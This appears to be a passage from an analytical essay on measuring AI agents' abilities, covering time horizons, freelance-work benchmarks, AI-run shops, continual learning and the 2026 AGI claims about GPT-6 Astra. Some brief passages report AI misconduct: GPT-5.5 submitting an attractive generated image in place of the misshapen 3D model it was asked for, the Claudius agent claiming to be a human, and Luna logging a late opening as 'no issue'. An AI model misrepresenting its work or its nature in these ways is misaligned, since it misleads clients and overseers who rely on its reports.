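METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few of METR's tasks are long enough. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve. The human times for such long tasks are also less certain, because human attempts were limited to eight hours.

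### From half the time to most of the time

Few employers would be satisfied with someone who succeeded half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In Ord's original half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, an agent's 50% horizon H is its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of H has an 80% chance of completing a task of length H × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × H. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds to 4 hours 50. The half-life model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

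Opus 4.5 was thus much less reliable on short tasks than you would expect from its headline figure. Under the half-life model, it would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but it failed 20%.

Hamilton's reanalysis, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant risk, explains part of the gap. It uses the formula

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall length scale. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. With the 50% point fixed at 4 hours 49 minutes, the two models compare like this:

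| Task length for a person | Constant risk | Falling risk, k = 0.6 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 34% | |

Falling risk makes the agent worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Even with falling risk, the predicted 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, and Opus 4.5's measured horizon was shorter than that too. A k of 0.48 would fit, closer to the 0.37 Hamilton estimated for people. Ord had expected something like this, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was no closer to the human value than the estimates for other agents. Ord says he is puzzled, and that the data for any single model are noisy.

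The low reliability may have a simpler explanation. If an agent always fails some tasks and always completes others, as GPT-5 did, its failures depend on the kind of task as well as its length, and it will fail some short tasks every time. Retrying also helps such an agent less. If failures were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed within two attempts 75% of the time. If it instead always completes a third of the tasks, always fails another third and has an even chance on the rest, it would succeed within two attempts only 58% of the time.

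The practical consequences depend on the cost of checking. Suppose a person would need h hours for a job, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours and always reveals a failure. If the person does failed jobs from scratch, using the agent saves time when

c < p × h

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, using it saves time on average only if checking the result takes less than about 2 hours 25 minutes. Running a set of tests takes far less than that, so a programmer can benefit greatly from an agent that fails half the time, but a lawyer who has to reread every source may not. An employer who gives Opus 4.5 ten separate 27-minute tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and checks none of them has an 11% chance that all ten are right.

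Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but estimates of the time horizon at that level are hardly usable. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes under the half-life model and about 15 seconds under the version with k = 0.6. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that the 99% horizons from the two differ by a factor of 20. METR says measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more very short tasks. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

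### A day, a year and a century

Sequoia extends the trend to predict when agents will reliably complete tasks that would take an expert a whole day (2028), a whole year (2034) or a hundred years (2037). It starts from an estimate that agents can now work reliably for about 30 minutes, close to Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, and assumes a doubling every seven months. With 8 working hours in a day and 2,000 in a year, the calculation from January 2026 comes out as follows:

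| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| A year | 12 | January 2033 | January 2030 |
| A century | 18.6 | November 2036 | March 2032 |

Sequoia's arithmetic is roughly right, and its dates are a little cautious. If a 50% success rate is enough, Opus 4.6 could handle day-long tasks within weeks of the essay. The forecast for when agents will reliably do a day's work is reasonable, at least for software.

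The claim about a century of work is much more doubtful. Sequoia's examples include cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and going through every customer support ticket ever filed, and most of that work divides into small independent pieces. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent could get through a century of support tickets with a horizon of only a few minutes. Rewriting the whole American tax code, another of Sequoia's examples, is closer to a single long task. But no person has ever spent a hundred working years on one task, so METR could not time a person doing it.

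The curve also mainly describes software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates. At four months per doubling, computer use trails by roughly two years. METR also says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

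### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that clients had paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects, such as making a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, or arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

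An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) gives the top score in July 2026 as 16.1%. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 38 in less than a year.

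Better models were only one cause of the improvement. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Still, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in otherwise similar conditions, so much of the recent gain probably comes from the model.

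The Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 results it displays would be acceptable as finished work. GPT-5.5 was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, which was crude and misshapen, but it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. An automated judge that the testers had tuned on earlier AI models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. A judge that can't use the design software properly won't open the 3D file and see that the model is misshapen.

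OpenAI's GDPval gives a far more favourable picture. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations | 480 tasks that experts wrote in banking, consulting and law |
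| Usual output | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | Short written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People, by comparison with a professional's work | People, by comparison with a professional's work | An AI model with a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, with judges preferring its work in 60% of cases and rating it equal in 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. People can therefore cite the same model as evidence that agents match professionals in a wide range of occupations or that they fail at nearly everything clients pay for, depending on which test they use.

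Later results count against one obvious explanation, the length of the projects, which Brand and Burnham mention. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest, yet the best model did much worse on them than on GDPval, partly because Mercor chose tasks that are hard for models and added irrelevant files for the agent to search through.

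The kind of output probably matters more. Language models are best at producing text, and GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards work that people can judge by looking or listening. Agents tested on the index also had to use free programs such as GIMP instead of Photoshop. GDPval supplies the necessary information or lets the model find it on the web. About 5% of its tasks require a view of a period that has since passed, so a model might look up what happened.

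The finding about length also weakens Sequoia's extrapolation, because if longer work isn't harder for agents outside software, a growing time horizon doesn't show how soon they will be able to do the work they can't do yet. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found little evidence, in text tasks, of the sudden threshold that Sequoia saw in programming. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 of these tasks, and the results showed broad, gradual improvement.

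None of the three work tests lets the agent ask the client a question or get feedback on a draft. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if agents scored very high, people would delegate more tasks to them and spend more time checking the results, as programmers already do. They don't think such scores would show that agents could replace whole jobs.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Running a shop is closer to a whole job, because it has no final answer and mistakes have lasting consequences. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, first tried this with Anthropic in Project Vend, where a version of Claude called Claudius sold snacks and other goods from a vending machine in Anthropic's office. At first it lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar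 Store* (2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that later changes stabilised profits. But Wall Street Journal reporters who got a similar machine persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the company's agents were good at using tools and handling smaller tasks but had trouble with long-term planning and judgment. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

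Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, had a mural painted and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, $61,186 was left after five months, a loss of about $39,000. The figures ultimately come from Andon Labs, which shows the accounts on screens in the shop, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

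The true loss is probably larger than the balance on the screens, which can hardly include every cost. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue and the cost of running the model at about $20,000 each. Five months' rent would be another $37,500, which would leave only about $1,500 of the displayed loss to cover wages, stock and fittings. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, but the shop has been taking in about $130.

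Luna made some bad decisions. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna still overlooked lateness when running on a newer model, Fable 5. In July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue", according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026).

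A loss in the first five months proves little by itself, since many new shops lose money and Andon Labs has no human-run shop to compare with this one. Luna also did much that AutoGPT could never have done. The amount of work left to people is stronger evidence against Sequoia's claim. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, reviews decisions such as the dismissal, and has stepped in when Luna overlooked employment law. One of the shop's employees told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", while the AI kept a checklist.

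Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a different manager, an agent called Mona, and similar trouble. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, found it still unprofitable after five months, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Over the summer, the café had thrown away a lot of unsold pastries. A human manager would probably have ordered fewer, but Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether and kept only a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball. A barista said that customers now came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

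## 2025 and 2026: the abilities that critics say are missing

Some critics think that lapses such as Luna losing track of its own attendance policy happen because language models lack a specific ability, and that greater skill won't make up for it. They mostly accept that the models are very capable, and many expect someone to solve the problem eventually. They disagree about whether the missing ability is learning from experience, learning from little data or forming new concepts.

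### An employee who never gets past the first day

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that language models lack the ability to learn from experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but he was more bothered that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, but he could teach a model such things only by adding to its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about it.

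Models do improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement was gone by the next session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to a form of amnesia.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under Patel's essay that people may learn at work much as models do in reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that both differences were of degree and shrinking. But the second difference is very large. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, compared with 10,000 in Ord's example of an attempt that yields at most one bit.

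Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was what held agents back in most work. Programming agents were then failing to match people who had only three hours, too little time for on-the-job learning to matter much. That was a good objection in 2025, but it gets weaker as agents succeed at longer tasks, because what people learn over months then accounts for more of the remaining difference.

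Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that October that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade, as Fortune (2025) reported. The faults he listed included poor computer use and too little intelligence, as well as the lack of continual learning for which people often cite his forecast. The Decoder reported that he expected many small improvements and, eventually, a need for fundamentally new approaches to learning. A year later, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that advanced AI could finish in weeks some technical work that would have taken experienced professionals years, but that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that agents don't work, but an agent could do such work without learning anything lasting from it.

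Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more radical objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, the model has no goal in the world and gets no correction from it. According to another Fortune report (2025), he had called language models a "dead end".

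This is a fair description of pretraining. It fits reinforcement learning on code less well, because the tests correct the model. But developers do that training before they release the model, and Sutton wants learning that never stops. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that no amount of training in advance will be enough, because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it will always need updating.

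### Four remedies

The main reason developers don't keep training a model after releasing it is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across the same weights, so adjusting them to learn something new can damage what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain divides the work, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and fairly separately while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers have tried four main ways around the problem.

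| Remedy | Where the lesson goes | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model is processing | Until the session ends | Working memory grows with every token |
| Memory files | Notes kept by the harness | Until someone deletes them | The notes leave things out, or the agent doesn't look |
| Training at test time | Weights, adjusted for one task or document | One task, or longer if the developer keeps the change | Little data, and forgetting |
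| Self-updating architecture | A part of the network that changes as it reads | Often only one text | Mostly tested on small models |

If six months at a firm fitted into a model's context, the model would in principle not need to change its weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives figures for the memory this could take. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. At 2,000 words an hour, a thousand hours of work come to at least 2 million tokens, or 640 gigabytes, over four times the size of the model's weights. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so a thousand hours would take 320 terabytes. After pretraining, the weights hold only 0.075 bits for each token of training text, about 35 million times less than working memory uses. Newer designs reduce the working memory, but the difference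 is so large that some kind of compression seems unavoidable.

Memory files summarize experience in words, which works better for facts than for taste or technique. Patel complains that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary left out the reason for it. Better summaries would help with that, but a video editor's sense of timing is harder to put into words.

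Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested training a model at test time in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They gave a model with 8 billion parameters ten solved examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. With the examples in the prompt, it got 50.5% right. They then made practice problems from the same examples, by hiding one answer and using the other examples as a prompt, and briefly trained a small set of extra weights on them. Accuracy rose to 57.8%. So a model can learn more from ten examples by training on them than by only having them in its prompt. But the extra weights were used for only one task, so the method avoids forgetting only because the model doesn't accumulate learning across tasks.

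*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the lessons last. A model with 7 billion parameters had to learn the contents of a short passage and later answer questions without seeing it:

1. The model reads the passage and writes out statements that follow from it.
2. The researchers train the model on those statements.
3. They test it on the questions. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the kind of statements that lead to good answers after training.

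The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on its own improved statements. Training on the passage is the ordinary way of putting a document into a model's weights, and it taught the model almost nothing. Any of these models could have answered most such questions with the passage in its prompt. When the researchers had the model learn one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

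An architecture that updates its own weights doesn't need a separate training step. In *Titans* (2025), Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google put a small network inside a larger one to serve as its memory. Leaving out a momentum term, the memory changes with each token like this:

M_new = (1 − a) × M_old − s × gradient of the memory's error

- M stands for the weights of the memory network.
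- a is the share of old content that it discards.
- s controls how much it changes in response to an error.

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, so surprising information changes the memory more. The researchers hid a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of other text and then asked for it. The best version of Titans found it over 95% of the time in all three variants of the test, while Mamba2, another design with a fixed-size memory, managed about 5% or less. But the largest of these models had only 760 million parameters, and finding a hidden number is much simpler than learning a job. The experiment is better evidence of a low-compute substitute for long context than of lasting learning.

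Sutton has worked on a different problem, which is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn as they keep training. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units to random values during training. With it, the network kept learning well. Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That claim goes beyond this experiment, which measured how well the network learned new pairs, not how well it remembered old ones.

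Companies that have put online learning into products avoid the shortage of data by training one skill on feedback from all their users. Cursor, a programming tool, uses more than 400 million requests a day to update the model that suggests edits, based on whether programmers accept the suggestions. An accounting agent at a single firm will never get that much feedback.

Patel thinks on-policy self-distillation could help here. At the end of a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher for the same model without the session. Training adjusts the weights so that the model without the session gives each next token about the same probability as the teacher. The method needs no program to score the work and provides a correction at every token instead of one at the end. However, it can only pass on what the model worked out during the session, including its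 mistakes.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. As far as the public can tell, that hasn't happened. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems in April. In late November, Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems "but it can't be my video editor".

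Patel had nevertheless changed his forecast by then. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. He still considers continual learning important. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintained that the models lack basic learning abilities and described GPT-6 as "narrow intelligence". He changed his mind about how soon AI systems will be able to do the research that could supply those abilities.

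Patel's claim about current models would be wrong if an agent began as a mediocre editor and, after six months of working with him, understood his preferences as well as a human editor would. As an employer, he wouldn't care whether the agent stored the lessons in its weights or its notes, but Sutton would, and he could reasonably ask whether the agent could keep learning for another ten years.

### A hundred thousand childhoods of text

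Ilya Sutskever told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students, one who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice and another who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. This would explain why a model can win programming contests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a new one and then bring back the original. He said he had ideas about what was missing but wouldn't discuss them, and he estimated that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

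Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares how much language people and models learn from. If people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour while awake, they encounter roughly 200 million by adulthood. LeCun's figure for a typical model's training set is 20 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times larger, and Patel thinks leading models now train on up to hundreds of trillions.

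The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which learn dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any one person does. Another objection is that people also inherit a lot from evolution. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain a pretrained network. It has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, while the weights of leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a much better way of learning, but that would support Patel's point. He adds that models still need enormous amounts of data after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, whereas a programmer can learn another programming language without hundreds of teachers.

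Larger networks learn more from the same text, so perhaps scale will close the gap. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted allows a rough check. Suppose a developer has divided the computation between parameters and text in the best way, then makes the network infinitely large and asks how much less text would give the same loss. The term for limited size disappears, so the term for limited text can grow to replace it. The text needed falls by a factor of

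(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the published constants and about 7 with the corrected ones, so Patel's figure of about 10 is roughly right. Both values are far below 100,000. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near infinite size, and it describes only one way of training on one kind of text. But it suggests that matching people's efficiency requires a better method, not just a bigger network.

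Models may not need so much text to learn language itself. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train models on at most 100 million words. The best have become good at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they have not become useful general assistants. Models may therefore need enormous training sets mostly for knowledge and reasoning.

Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet and then use vast amounts of computation for even the simplest query. His standard requires a system to be more compact than people are, so people fail it by definition. The standard is a reasonable description of an ideal intelligence, but a system could fall far short of it and still do everything a typical person can.

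AI companies' practical answer is that waste during training may not matter, because they pay for training once and then use the result in billions of sessions. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds this approach hard to reconcile with short timelines. If companies were close to a system that learned like a person, spending so much on teaching models to use Excel and web browsers would be pointless. A company might still do so because customers want those skills now, but the spending suggests that companies don't expect current models to pick up such skills easily on their own.

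A model could also learn slowly during training and then quickly afterwards, from information in its context. In the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that this can happen. Patel's recent claim that people master new video games much faster than AI does is therefore too broad, at least for small grid-based games. Sutskever's claim is harder to assess, because these games cover only one narrow kind of novelty and OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar environments.

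To test Sutskever's claim fairly, researchers would give people and a model the same limited instruction in a field that developers had deliberately left out of the model's training, then compare their progress. If the model kept up with the people across many such fields, Sutskever would be wrong about generalization. Bach could still object to the amount of training data, unless a developer trained an equally capable model on about 200 million tokens.

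### The leap to a new concept

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack the creative leap. According to IT之家, he thinks AI systems would need to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to develop an intuition for the physical world before they derive formulas or write code. His argument is close to LeCun's case for world models, but it concerns discovery rather than everyday competence.

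Einstein's work on gravity is a good example of such a leap. In 1907 he noticed that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, and he took this to mean that gravity and acceleration are equivalent over small regions. That principle did not follow from the physics of the time, but Einstein could derive a great deal from it.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few people would pass, so failing can't show that a system is less capable than a typical human. The test fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

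The 1911 cut-off is a problem because part of Einstein's leap would be in the training data. By then he had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and used it to predict that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. The system would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the right equations, which took Einstein several more years. A cut-off of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better. Patel suggests a corpus that ends in 1700, which would require the system to reinvent much of modern physics and mathematics on the way.

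Old text is also scarce. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a small language model, on 80 billion tokens from before 1913, which is 1/250 of the training set LeCun calls typical. A model might fail the Einstein test because it was trained on too little text to become good at physics. That would confirm the complaint about data but would not settle the one about creativity. A pass would also need checking, because later editions of old books contain modern notes and the wording of the question could reveal which facts matter. For example, asking a model to unify gravity with the geometry of spacetime would give it most of the idea of general relativity.

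Ord makes a similar complaint about mathematics. In a passage that Patel quotes, he sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields, although they are starting to automate proof. Patel replies that these systems have solved famous problems without that ability. Patel thus accepts that something is missing and disputes only its importance, which depends on the job. A system that solves any clearly stated problem can be very useful to an engineer, but a theoretical physicist may need help stating the problem.

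Zahavy would be wrong if a language model trained without embodied simulation produced a concept that wasn't in its data, and specialists adopted it because it explained things their old concepts couldn't. If a language model with an early training cut-off passed the Einstein test, that would come close to proving him wrong. Repeated failures by language models would support him only weakly unless a system trained in simulated worlds succeeded on the same material.

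### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to measure what is missing. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...", and scores this across ten abilities worth ten points each. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which test scores correlate across people.

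| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for memory storage supports Patel's complaint, since this category tests whether a system can keep new information between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues think very long contexts cover up this weakness, and that search tools do the same for unreliable retrieval, where the models lose points for inventing facts. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test the whole system with its tools, would presumably give more credit for long contexts and search tools.

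Memory storage didn't improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a straight line through their total scores, which would reach 100% in early 2029, is a poor forecast. Most of the 30-point gain came from mathematics, reasoning and the ability to handle images and sound. On-the-spot reasoning has probably improved a good deal since GPT-5, given that the best models now score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

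Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and concede that other weights are possible. The exact weights matter much less than the decision to add the scores. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would still score 51%. But adding gives 90% to a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage, although they say such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores would give both that system and GPT-5 zero. Multiplying is closer to Legg's test, in which one missing ability is enough to fail, while adding is closer to how a customer might value a tool that somebody else can supervise.

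Human psychometrics gives the list a basis that no AI company chose to suit its own products. But the theory comes from differences between people, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly everyone has. Few psychologists would test whether an adult can remember what her job is throughout the day or notice that a customer has left. The ten abilities also may not correlate in machines as they do in people, so a total of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 resembles someone with 57% of an adult's ability.

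## September to December 2026: AGI is declared and disputed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman, its president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era the same day. Three days later the head of Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man said how to check this, so the dispute turned to Astra's test scores and a list of tasks that Marcus had helped draw up in 2024, and soon to mathematics.

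### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch briefing, Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission, according to Huxiu.

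AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a review by an association of AGI researchers, quotes Brockman's most definite statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there". It cites Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* as the source, but the published transcript of that interview doesn't contain the quote. In the transcript, Brockman says that "we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold. That is weaker, although Axios's account suggests that the stronger version is a fair summary of his view.

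Brockman told Stratechery that his criterion is a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the lessons are stored in the weights or in notes the model writes for itself. By that standard, agents with memory files already learn a little, though Patel's agents also had notes and still didn't become good editors. Brockman didn't say how much a system would have to learn, so it is hard to see what result would prove him wrong.

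Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that he promised 400,000 more chips, and that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

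This was Huang's second declaration of AGI that year. In the first, according to TechSpot (2026), he pointed to the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, a clear example of the equivalence reading. That conflicts with his later claim that AGI arrived with Astra. According to Nvidia, Huang resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now.

### Tests that nobody has run

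Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with those that researchers have proposed since 1950. For many of them there is no direct evidence:

- Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. The evidence comes from earlier GPT models.
- The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for through its design. Here too the society had only earlier GPT models to go on.
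- The coffee test, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A language model would need a robot body even to attempt it.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test concerns the share of ordinary paid jobs that a machine can do. Tests such as GDPval come closest, but they leave out most of what a job involves.

The best direct evidence is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. ARC Prize says that saturating the test doesn't prove AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules.

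The society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* rightly points out that a missing test doesn't count as a failure. The review is therefore a better argument against Brockman and Huang's confidence than against Astra being AGI.

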